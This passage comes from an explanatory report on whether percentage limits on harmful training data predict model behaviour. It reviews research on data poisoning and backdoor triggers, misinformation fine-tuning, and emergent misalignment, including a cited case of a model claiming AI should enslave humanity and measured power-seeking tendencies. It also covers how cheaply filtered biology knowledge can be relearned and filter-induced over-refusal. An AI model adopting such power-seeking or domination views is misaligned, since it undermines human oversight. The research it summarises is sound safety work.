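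Removing duplicates can reduce this risk without changing the contamination rate. Suppose every document in a corpus appears twice and 3% of them are prohibited content. If the developer deletes one copy of each, the rate is still 3%, but each private detail appears half as many times in the training data. A spot check of the rate would not detect this improvement.

### When clean data push back

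A reader's comment on the post by Draganov and colleagues suggests a way to reconcile the findings. The backdoor in the pretraining experiments depended on a rare string that appeared only in the planted documents, so adding ordinary documents did not train the model to respond to it differently. An attitude to a country is different, because many ordinary examples express or imply another attitude.

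A simplified calculation makes the idea more precise. A model learns to predict text, so it tends to reproduce how often different continuations follow a given context. Suppose *b* documents make a false claim about a subject and *g* documents give the accurate version. The share that matters is then roughly

*b* / (*b* + *g*)

and not *b* divided by the whole corpus. For a trigger that appears in 250 planted documents and nowhere else, *g* is zero and the share is 100%, however large the corpus is. The medical topics that Alber and colleagues attacked had well over 200,000 mentions each on average. Planting 250 false documents on such a topic would give a share of about 0.12%, and a corpus with ten times as much accurate text would reduce it to 0.012%.

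If text about vaccines made up 0.1% of the corpus, misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the corpus would be 1% of the training text on that subject. This helps to explain how such a small share of the corpus could affect a model's answers about vaccines. But the calculation leaves out a lot, including that a model needs enough examples to learn anything, which may be why 100 planted documents failed where 250 worked, and that it applies what it learns about one subject to others.

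The main experiments differ in how much the clean data contradict the bad data:

| Study | What the model learns | What the effect follows | Competing evidence in the clean data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues | A response to a rare trigger | Number of examples | None |
| Wei and colleagues | The wording of a particular text | Copies relative to corpus size | Little, but unrelated text may cause forgetting |
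| Graf and colleagues | A preference between two companies | Mostly the share | Ordinary text about both companies |
| Draganov and colleagues | A favourable attitude | The share | Answers with other attitudes |

This pattern supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the experiments also used different models, behaviours and stages of training. In another test by Draganov and colleagues, a mixture of half strongly effective examples and half clean ones had no effect. When they replaced the clean half with examples that had little effect on their own, the model took on the attitude. They concluded that the weak examples still contributed something, while a reader suggested that the clean examples had counteracted the effective ones. Neither account easily explains why a 40% mixture worked in their other test. Some cases also fit no simple rule. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), for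 example, describes poisoned fine-tuning data whose effect can grow stronger with dilution.

Well-known facts should be hard to overturn if competing evidence protects a model. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested this by further training existing models on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. With 500 statements per fact, two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases each. With 1,000, both preferred the false one every time, and six other models did so in at least 95.8% of cases. Earlier training gave the models some protection, but a large enough number of false statements overcame it.

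The old knowledge had not disappeared, however. In a guessing game that used the same facts indirectly, the models chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements. Later training on the correct facts restored the direct answers but not all the decisions that relied on them, so clean data can reduce harm on one measure but not on another.

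Tian and Rizoiu also tested a real case, which probably had much less competing evidence. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, and police charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The researchers further trained a model on 256,000 tokens, 1.76% of which came from 100 passages from the misleading posts.

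In 15 of 36 answers about the fires, the resulting models claimed that there had been arson arrests. Models trained on neutral text made this claim once, and models trained on corrected versions of the posts made it three times. Most of the questions did not mention arson. The false material's share of tokens was below all three Chinese limits.

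## How conduct changes with the share of harmful data

The misleading bushfire posts changed a model's answers even though they made up less than 2% of its further training data. That result alone doesn't show whether 1% would have been harmless, or 10% much worse. To find out, researchers train several models on different shares of harmful data and plot a dose-response curve, which shows how a measured behaviour changes as the share grows.

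Experiments on general quality, toxicity and misalignment have not found a curve that stays flat up to about 5% harmful data and then rises steeply. Such a curve would make a 5% limit easy to defend. In these experiments, some curves rise from very small shares, one is flat until 75%, and one falls before it rises.

The same share also represents different amounts and kinds of data at different stages of training. In pretraining, 5% can be billions of tokens of web text, mostly unrelated to how an assistant should behave. In fine-tuning, it may be 300 examples that each show the model how to answer a user.

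### General quality

The broadest effect of bad data is on how well a model predicts ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this by pretraining models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They poisoned a web corpus with short chat exchanges in which a trigger was followed by either random characters or French text. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one of the same size on the same number of tokens, then compared how well the two predicted clean text.

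Write *ε* for the share of training tokens that are poison. The damage *Δ* is the relative increase in perplexity:

*Δ* = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

A *Δ* of 0.03 means that the poisoned model's perplexity on clean text is 3% higher. Halder and colleagues found that the damage approximately follows a power law:

*Δ* ≈ *C* × *ε*ᵃ

The constant *C* sets the overall size of the damage, and the exponent *a* sets how fast the damage shrinks as the share of poisoned data falls.

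Standard theory predicts that *a* = 2. To see why, imagine a model with a single adjustable value, *θ*. Its loss on clean text (the error that training reduces) is lowest at some value *θ*₀ and rises on both sides like the walls of a bowl. Near the bottom, the extra loss is about ½*H*(*θ* − *θ*₀)², where *H* measures how steeply the walls curve. The poison pulls *θ* away from *θ*₀ with a force of *εg*, where *g* is the slope of the loss on the poisoned text. Training settles where the two forces cancel:

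*H*(*θ* − *θ*₀) + *εg* ≈ 0, so *θ* − *θ*₀ ≈ −*εg*/*H*

The model therefore moves a distance proportional to *ε*. Putting that distance into the formula for the bowl gives

extra loss ≈ *ε*²*g*²/(2*H*)

For small changes, the relative increase in perplexity almost equals the increase in loss, so it also grows with the square of the share of harmful data. Halder and colleagues proved that this squared growth holds for any number of adjustable values, provided the loss is smooth and the clean model has reached a minimum of the loss.

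The exponents they fitted to real models weren't whole numbers and changed during training. In their account, the exponent starts near 1, then falls in smaller models and rises towards a value between 1 and 2 in larger ones. They suggest that unfinished training is the cause. A real model stops learning before it reaches the minimum of its loss, and the loss is so flat in some directions that a little poisoned data moves the model a long way. This explanation is a hypothesis, because their exact results are for a much simpler mathematical model.

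The exponent matters a great deal for a percentage limit. This table shows how much of the damage done at 5% would remain at lower shares, for four illustrative exponents:

| Share of poison | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 89% | 80% | 72% | 64% |
| 2% | 63% | 40% | 25% | 16% |
| 1% | 45% | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.04% |

A power law has no threshold. Halving the share from 10% to 5% reduces the damage by the same factor as halving it from 1% to 0.5%. A regulator could still pick 5% by deciding how much loss of quality to accept, but it would need to know *C* and *a* for the models it regulates. Both were higher for larger models at the end of their training budgets.

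The law may also not hold at very small shares, as Halder and colleagues warn, so their results don't rule out that shares far below those they tested are safe. Good general quality is also weak evidence of good conduct. If the exponent is 1, the 250 planted documents that gave a 13-billion-parameter model a backdoor would do about 1/31,000 of the damage to general quality that a 5% share does, too little for ordinary tests to detect.

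### Toxicity after filtering

An older pretraining experiment measured conduct more directly. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used Perspective API to give every document in the Pile and C4 corpora a toxicity score from 0 to 1. They removed the documents above a certain score, pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest, and repeated this with increasingly strict cut-offs. They then gave the models prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The changes below are averages over three such tests, relative to a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

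| Documents removed | Share of the Pile removed | Change in toxic output | Share of C4 removed | Change in toxic output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score above 0.95 | 0.9% | −1.9% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Score above 0.9 | 2.6% | −9.2% | 5.1% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 9.2% | −18.1% | 14.2% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 19.3% | −26.7% | 24.2% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 39.9% | −31.1% | 39.2% | −52.1% |

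Toxic output fell steadily as the filter became stricter, and most of the reduction came from removing documents that a lenient definition of toxicity would not count as toxic. Filtering out 40% of the Pile lowered the model's score for toxic continuations of toxic prompts only from 88.9 to 78.5.

If every document that scores above 0.9 counts as prohibited content, C4 has a contamination rate of 5.1% and just fails a 5% limit. Removing the documents above 0.95 lowered the rate to 2.9%, well under the limit, but didn't change toxic output. Toxic output fell, by 9%, only when the researchers also removed the remaining documents above 0.9.

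Any single step is weak evidence by itself, because toxic output also changed for reasons unrelated to the amount of toxic text. When Longpre and colleagues removed the 9.4% of C4 with the lowest writing quality, toxic output rose by 7.3%. When they instead removed the 26.7% with the highest quality, it rose by 9.7%. Removing Wikipedia, which makes up about 2% of the Pile, raised it by 4.2%. These changes are as large as the effect of removing the most toxic 2.6% of the Pile.

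The researchers also fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text, as a moderation tool has to, and the models pretrained on filtered data did slightly worse. Their scores fell by 0.5%, 0.9% and 1.0% for the first three filters on the Pile, and by 5.2% for the strictest filter on C4. The best result, a 1.4% improvement, came from removing the 7.8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores, but this also increased toxic output by 15.6%.

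### Toxic data and later correction

A model that recognises toxicity well might also be easier to train not to produce it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining models with about 1 billion parameters on C4 and adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 the same and trained each version twice.

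Before any treatment, the models' output became more toxic as the share of 4chan data rose, at least up to 20%. The researchers tested the models with ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished passages that tend to provoke toxic endings. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the model trained only on C4 scored 41.4 on ToxiGen and 31.2 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the model with 10% 4chan data scored 49.5 and 46.1.

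Developers seldom release a model straight from pretraining, however. They usually fine-tune it on good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and often also on pairs of answers, one better than the other, so that it learns to prefer the better kind. A common method for the second step is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Li and colleagues applied both methods, with these results:

| 4chan share in pretraining | ToxiGen, supervised fine-tuning | ToxiGen, DPO | RealToxicityPrompts, supervised fine-tuning | RealToxicityPrompts, DPO |
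| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 25.8 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 26.4 | 16.0 |

After DPO, the order reversed, and the model trained with 10% 4chan data was much less toxic than the one trained without any. Toxicity was lowest at 10% to 15%, two to three times the Chinese limit, and started to rise again above that. Supervised fine-tuning produced the same pattern, but the differences were so small that they would be weak evidence on their own.

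The 10% model had a similar advantage under steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. Steering also makes a model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. With weak steering, the 10% model was less toxic than the clean model with medium steering (16.3 versus 28.3 on ToxiGen) and had a lower loss on ordinary text (2.65 versus 2.72). Under strong steering, 38.5% of deliberate attacks succeeded on the 10% model, compared with 46% on the clean model. Without steering, about 80% succeeded on either model.

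Li and colleagues attribute this to how models store concepts. A model has fewer internal dimensions than concepts to represent, so rare concepts share directions with unrelated ones. Suppressing a rare concept therefore also disturbs the concepts that share its direction. In a toy model, they showed that a pattern became more distinct from the others as it appeared more often in training. Simple classifiers applied to the larger models' internal activity also detected toxicity more accurately when the training data included 4chan.

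The researchers call 10% abusive text a good value for their small models and say that developers should find their own by experiment. A developer that added abusive text and released the model without further training would release a more toxic model. The reasoning doesn't apply to a leaked address or a bomb-making manual, where the harm lies in what the model can reproduce. But for offensive language, the experiment contradicts the assumption behind a percentage limit, that a model trained on less of it always behaves better in use.

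### Bad medical advice in fine-tuning

Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when it appears after training on a narrow and apparently unrelated kind of bad example. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and that its answers to unrelated questions then included the claim that AI should enslave humanity.

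Kaplan's own experiment is one of the few to vary the share of harmful data. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions. Each question came with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. He changed only the share of harmful answers, keeping the questions, the size of the set and the amount of training the same.

He then asked the models thirty non-medical questions, each in six wordings, to test whether they would turn down resources, access or autonomy that their task didn't require. An answer counted as aligned only if the model declined. The table shows how much the share of aligned answers changed, in percentage points, compared with a model fine-tuned on correct advice alone. It also shows how often the models gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

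| Harmful share | Aligned answers, reasoning on | Aligned answers, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | −1.5 | – | – | – |
| 5% | −0.6 | – | – | – |
| 7.5% | 0.0 | – | – | – |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
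| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the curve appears to have a clear threshold. No change is distinguishable from zero up to 75% harmful data, and the drop appears between 75% and 90%. Someone who saw only these results could conclude that a fine-tuning set can safely contain 75% bad advice.

With reasoning off, the same models got steadily worse as the share of bad advice increased. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, did too. Its share of aligned answers fell by 18.6 points at 75% bad advice and by 30.6 at 100%. Readings of Qwen's internal activity also rose with the share of bad advice. By 75%, the reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value in the model trained only on bad advice. The bad advice had changed Qwen even at lower shares, but reasoning kept the change out of its answers.

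At a dose of 75%, just 256 tokens of reasoning cut the drop from 20.9 points to 4.7, even though Kaplan usually stopped the model before it had finished reasoning. The model's reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so he found little sign that it was hiding bad intentions. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. Another is that reasoning lets the model's earlier safety training take effect again. Either way, the apparent safe region depends on reasoning, which operators often shorten or switch off to save money.

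### Is there a safe region below 5%?

Kaplan's results don't settle whether small doses are harmless. The reasoning-off results start at 25%, where the change in aligned answers is within the margin of error. The test could reliably detect only a change of about 8 points or more at that dose. If the effects grew linearly from zero to the 25% result, a 5% dose would lower aligned answers by about one point and produce harmful answers to 1.6% of medical questions. A test of this size would miss the one-point drop, so the data are consistent both with small doses being harmless and with harm growing in proportion to the dose.

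Kaplan cites one claim of a safe region, from Parekh (2026), who built CANARY, a detector for harmful fine-tuning data. Parekh claims that a harmful share below 7.5% leaves no visible trace in a model's output. A 5% limit would fall within that region, but whether a trace is visible depends on how closely someone examines the output. Published rates of emergent misalignment in open models are often below 1%. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model, while one well-known test has eight questions. If an assistant gives harmful advice in an extra 0.5% of conversations, that adds 5,000 cases per million conversations.

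Even fine-tuning data with no harmful examples doesn't guarantee good conduct. After fine-tuning on only correct medical advice, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off. Kaplan therefore compared the models trained on harmful data with these models, not with the originals.

China allows no known risky content in fine-tuning data, which would rule out all of these doses, but subtly harmful advice is easy to miss. The language model that graded Kaplan's medical answers labelled only 77% of the known harmful answers as harmful, though it mislabelled none of the correct ones. At a dose of 5%, the set contains 300 harmful answers, and a filter with the same accuracy would miss about 70 of them.

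A limit set as a percentage of the whole training corpus would be useless here. If each of the 6,000 examples had 300 tokens, the set would total 1.8 million tokens, or about 0.0004% of a 500-billion-token pretraining corpus. A developer could make every example harmful while barely changing the overall contamination rate.

### Text about how AI behaves

In pretraining, a much larger amount of text can have a modest effect, depending on what it describes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up misaligned behaviour from writing about AI, including science fiction and research on AI risk. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data in a stage called midtraining.

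One model received the data unchanged. For another, the researchers used a list of terms to remove text about AI and about hostile non-human characters, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. Two more received the unchanged data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

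The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The researchers had written synthetic documents about scenarios similar to those in the article-based questions but not the textbook-based ones, so the textbook-based questions show whether the effect generalised.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
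| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| 1% about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The two additions were the same size, but one raised the misaligned share by 6 points and the other lowered it by 36. The increase is the weaker result, because 51% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing and the share did not rise on the textbook questions. The reduction is large and appeared on both sets of questions.

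Adding 1% of good examples also worked better than removing 9.3% of the data. This fits the idea that a model's behaviour depends on the balance between competing texts on the same subject. Under a rule that only counts bad items, a developer gets no credit for adding good ones, even where that improves the model's behaviour more than removing bad ones.

Timing also mattered, as about a tenth of the aligned text worked at least as well when it came near the end of training. Tice and colleagues tested this in models trained without the natural text about AI. When they spread about 5.5 billion tokens of aligned examples over the whole of training, or about 1% of everything the model read, the misaligned share on article questions was 4.2%. When they used only 500 million tokens, or about 0.09%, all in midtraining, the misaligned share was 2.3%.

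### What later training overrides

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, with 2.15 million conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on unchanged data still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with extra aligned examples. The further training narrowed the gap between them from 36 percentage points to 25.

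The model with extra misaligned examples ended up better than the one with unchanged data. This resembles the result with 4chan posts, and the researchers suggest the same explanation, that early exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier to correct. But when they added the misaligned text late in training, the increase in misalignment could persist through the stages that followed. The same kind of text can therefore help or harm the finished model depending on when it appears in training, which a spot check of the corpus doesn't show.

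These figures probably overstate how much survives in a commercial model. Only about 7% of the conversations concerned safety, and those dealt mostly with misuse and toxic requests, not deception or power-seeking. Leading developers also use methods absent from the study, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting misaligned in a real task.

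Later training can undo good behaviour too. The developers of Kaplan's Qwen and Llama models had already trained them to behave safely, but training on 6,000 harmful answers was enough to change their behaviour. Tice and colleagues found that aligned examples in pretraining did not protect a model against this kind of emergent misalignment.

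## Removing dangerous knowledge by filtering

Toxicity, compliance with harmful requests and power-seeking are tendencies in how a model behaves, which makes them different from knowledge. If a model has learned dangerous instructions, its refusal to share them may last only until someone finds a way around it. A model that never learned them can't give working instructions, even if it complies with every harmful request. Developers can therefore try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing the text that teaches it before training.

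This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can't supervise the copies, and users can undo refusal training with a little fine-tuning.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried filtering out biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. As a safer stand-in for the most dangerous knowledge, they used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on virology, genetics and related fields.

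Their filter has two stages. First, a simple program flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 scientific papers on these subjects. A classifier then processes the flagged documents and clears those it classifies as harmless. More than 91% of documents pass the first stage, so the classifier only has to process the rest, and the whole process took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

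The strong version of the filter removes every document the word list flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The weak version is identical in pretraining but adds the classifier in midtraining. It removed 4.96% of the midtraining documents.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The biology test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other language models could all pick the right answer without being given the question. They also used a harder format, in which the model is given each of the four answers separately and a program compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. Random guessing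 scores 25% in this format too.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, four answers shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

In the harder format, the filtered models scored about as well as chance, and their general ability hardly changed. But the unfiltered model hadn't learned much of this biology. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size with far more training, scored 64.6% with the four answers shown. The experiment therefore can't show how well the same filter would work on a much more capable model.

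### Further training and supplied text

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of papers they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

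This resistance is large compared with that of other methods but small in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the safeguard with less than $100 of computing time. Getting that text may be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo et al., 2026) re-examined the released models and concluded that removing information doesn't by itself guarantee slow relearning.

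Developers can also train a model during pretraining to get worse at predicting the text they filter out. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this with medical text in *DETER*. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did.

O'Brien and colleagues had less success with false information. Mixing deliberately corrupted biology papers into the midtraining data had no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores. They suspect the corrupted papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

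Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. The filtered models did well on a new set of 1,000 biology questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself, though its user could also find them without the model. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

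### Why 8.42% is not a contamination rate

The 8.42% is the share of documents that the strong filter removed, not the share that were dangerous. On a labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. More than a third of that test set was target text, which is presumably far rarer on the web. If 1% of the pretraining documents were targets and the list caught 98% of them, about 88% of the removed documents would be false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure what share of the pretraining documents were targets.

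Published samples show that even with the classifier switched on, the filter removed midtraining documents such as a review of the causes of Crohn's disease, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer.

None of these documents appears to contain any of the risks on the Chinese list. More importantly, most of the documents the filter was meant to catch wouldn't either. A technical paper on virology doesn't incite anyone, discriminate against anyone or reveal a private address. An assessor might stretch the item on endangering people's health to cover such papers, but would then have to distinguish them from ordinary medical writing. On a normal reading, a corpus could have a contamination rate of 0% and still contain all the knowledge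 that O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove.

Adding dangerous biology to the list of prohibited data wouldn't solve the problem if the limit stayed at a few percent. With a less cautious classifier setting, the two-stage filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If that is close to the true share, the unfiltered corpus already meets the 5%, 4% and 2% limits, yet the model trained on it knew much more of the biology than the filtered models did. Five percent of 550 billion tokens is 27.5 billion, about 90 times as many as the researchers used when they tried to restore the knowledge.

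The amount removed is also a poor guide to the effect. Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, and removed different groups of viral proteins from the training data. In models with 650 million parameters, removing 0.11% of the entries raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing 4.8%, or 42 times as many, raised it by 0.161, only 1.6 times as much. The narrow filter had most of the effect because it removed the proteins that mattered most to the score. The effects grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters, but fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for under $80. The researchers trained each model only once, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance.

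### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text, and it can still leave fragments of dangerous knowledge in the documents that pass the filter. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English training documents that contained occasional French phrases. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites this as a reason to filter individual tokens.

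The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. A small classifier labeled each token as medical or not. In one version, the model could read the tokens labeled medical but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced those tokens, so the model never saw them.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by calculating how much computing power an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss on medical text as each filtered model. To match the largest model trained with placeholders, it would have needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power used to train that model. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

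The filtered models scored at about chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine that they were meant to retain, but not in other subjects.

Filtering also made relearning slower. The researchers fine-tuned the largest models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. The model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, a leading method for removing knowledge after training. The model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

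### When some of the text slips through

Every large filter misses something. To see how much this matters, Rathi and Radford randomly reversed some of their classifier's decisions before training. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective, but further errors did less damage. Their best classifier already disagreed with 11% of the reference labels, so better labels might have produced a stronger effect than they reported.

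A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by making it flag far more tokens. This removes nearly all the medical text and much of everything else. A large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains, but it performs somewhat worse on all of them. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend with size could reverse, because a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

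*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, measured how much models learn from known amounts of text that a filter misses. The researchers trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled, as an imperfect classifier would. With ordinary filtering, even a few missed examples made the models much better at Spanish.

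An alternative to filtering is to let the model learn the unwanted knowledge in parameters that can be deleted later. In one experiment, researchers reserved a small share of a model's parameters for Spanish and let text labelled as Spanish change only those. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero. Unlabelled Spanish text could change any parameter, but it mostly changed the reserved ones because they had already specialised in Spanish.

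They define leakage as

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / missed Spanish tokens

The numerator is the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to learn the same amount. For filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. In one run with the new method, the labels missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, but the model learned only as much as an ordinary one would from 965,000, so leakage was about 0.007. A filter would have to catch about 99.87% of the Spanish to let only 965,000 tokens through. In the largest of these models, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when the labels missed up to 40%.

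Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The table shows how much of the original computing power an unfiltered model would need to match each result. A low figure for biology means the removal worked, while a low figure in any other column means the model also lost knowledge it was meant to keep.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
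| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove biology articles | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Remove biology and related articles | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Reserve parameters, then delete them | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The general figures exceed 100% for filtering because the researchers replaced the removed articles with more training on other subjects. After they removed every article labelled as biology, the model still learned some biology, presumably in part from articles on medicine and other related subjects.

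Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens in this corpus. If biology were prohibited content and an assessor counted tokens, the corpus would pass a 5% or 4% limit without any filtering.

These models are tiny by current standards, and predicting Wikipedia text is very different from helping someone build a weapon. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the approach to a single model with several removable modules, which nearly matches five separately filtered models. A developer could give vetted researchers the full model and everyone else a version without the modules that contain dangerous knowledge.

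### Why filtering may work less well for tendencies

The success with biology seems to conflict with earlier findings by Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues that models trained on data with less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small set of documents, and a model that hasn't seen them can't easily improvise it. Being rude, or trying to comply with a harmful request, requires no such knowledge, so removing examples may not prevent it.

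They tested this conjecture on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from the study by Maini and colleagues, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Variants of the filtered model were only slightly better at resisting fine-tuning on harmful answers, and were much more vulnerable to prompts that begin with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Both results fit the conjecture, but the models were small, and the grader scored answers for correctness as well as willingness, so the test didn't measure tendency alone.

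Rathi and Radford found more support for this when they trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the others. They think this worked because the model only had to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That wouldn't work for toxicity, because an insult can consist entirely of words the model has seen in harmless sentences.

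The same experiment shows that removing knowledge can make a model harder to control. After document filtering, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered models also had trouble distinguishing medical fields, so a developer might be unable to train them to discuss neurology but refuse questions about infectious disease.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a slightly different distinction, stating that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Both versions allow for filtering to have some effect on tendencies. Longpre and colleagues reduced toxic output by filtering, and Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices in the same way, but they measured those changes before safety training and without anyone trying to reverse them. The conjecture is more plausible as a claim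 about how well the effects of filtering withstand attempts to reverse them, because a model can relearn a tendency from a few examples but needs the scientific material itself to relearn a body of science.

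## Data that is harmless item by item

Filters and spot checks judge each item on its own. The contamination rate can predict how a model will behave only if a reviewer can tell from an item's content whether it does harm, and if the harm from many items is roughly the sum of the harm from each. Researchers have found exceptions to both assumptions.

### The assumption that effects add up

Suppose a corpus consists of *d* items, and *z*₁ is 1 if the first item is used in training and 0 if it is left out, and so on for the others. An additive model then predicts some measure of behaviour, such as the share of harmful answers, as

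behaviour = θ₀ + θ₁*z*₁ + θ₂*z*₂ + … + (the same for every item up to *d*)

Each θ is one item's contribution, whatever else is in the corpus. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as a baseline and adds terms such as *z*₁*z*₂, which count only when both items are present. A percentage limit is cruder than the baseline because it gives every prohibited item the same θ and every other item a θ of zero.

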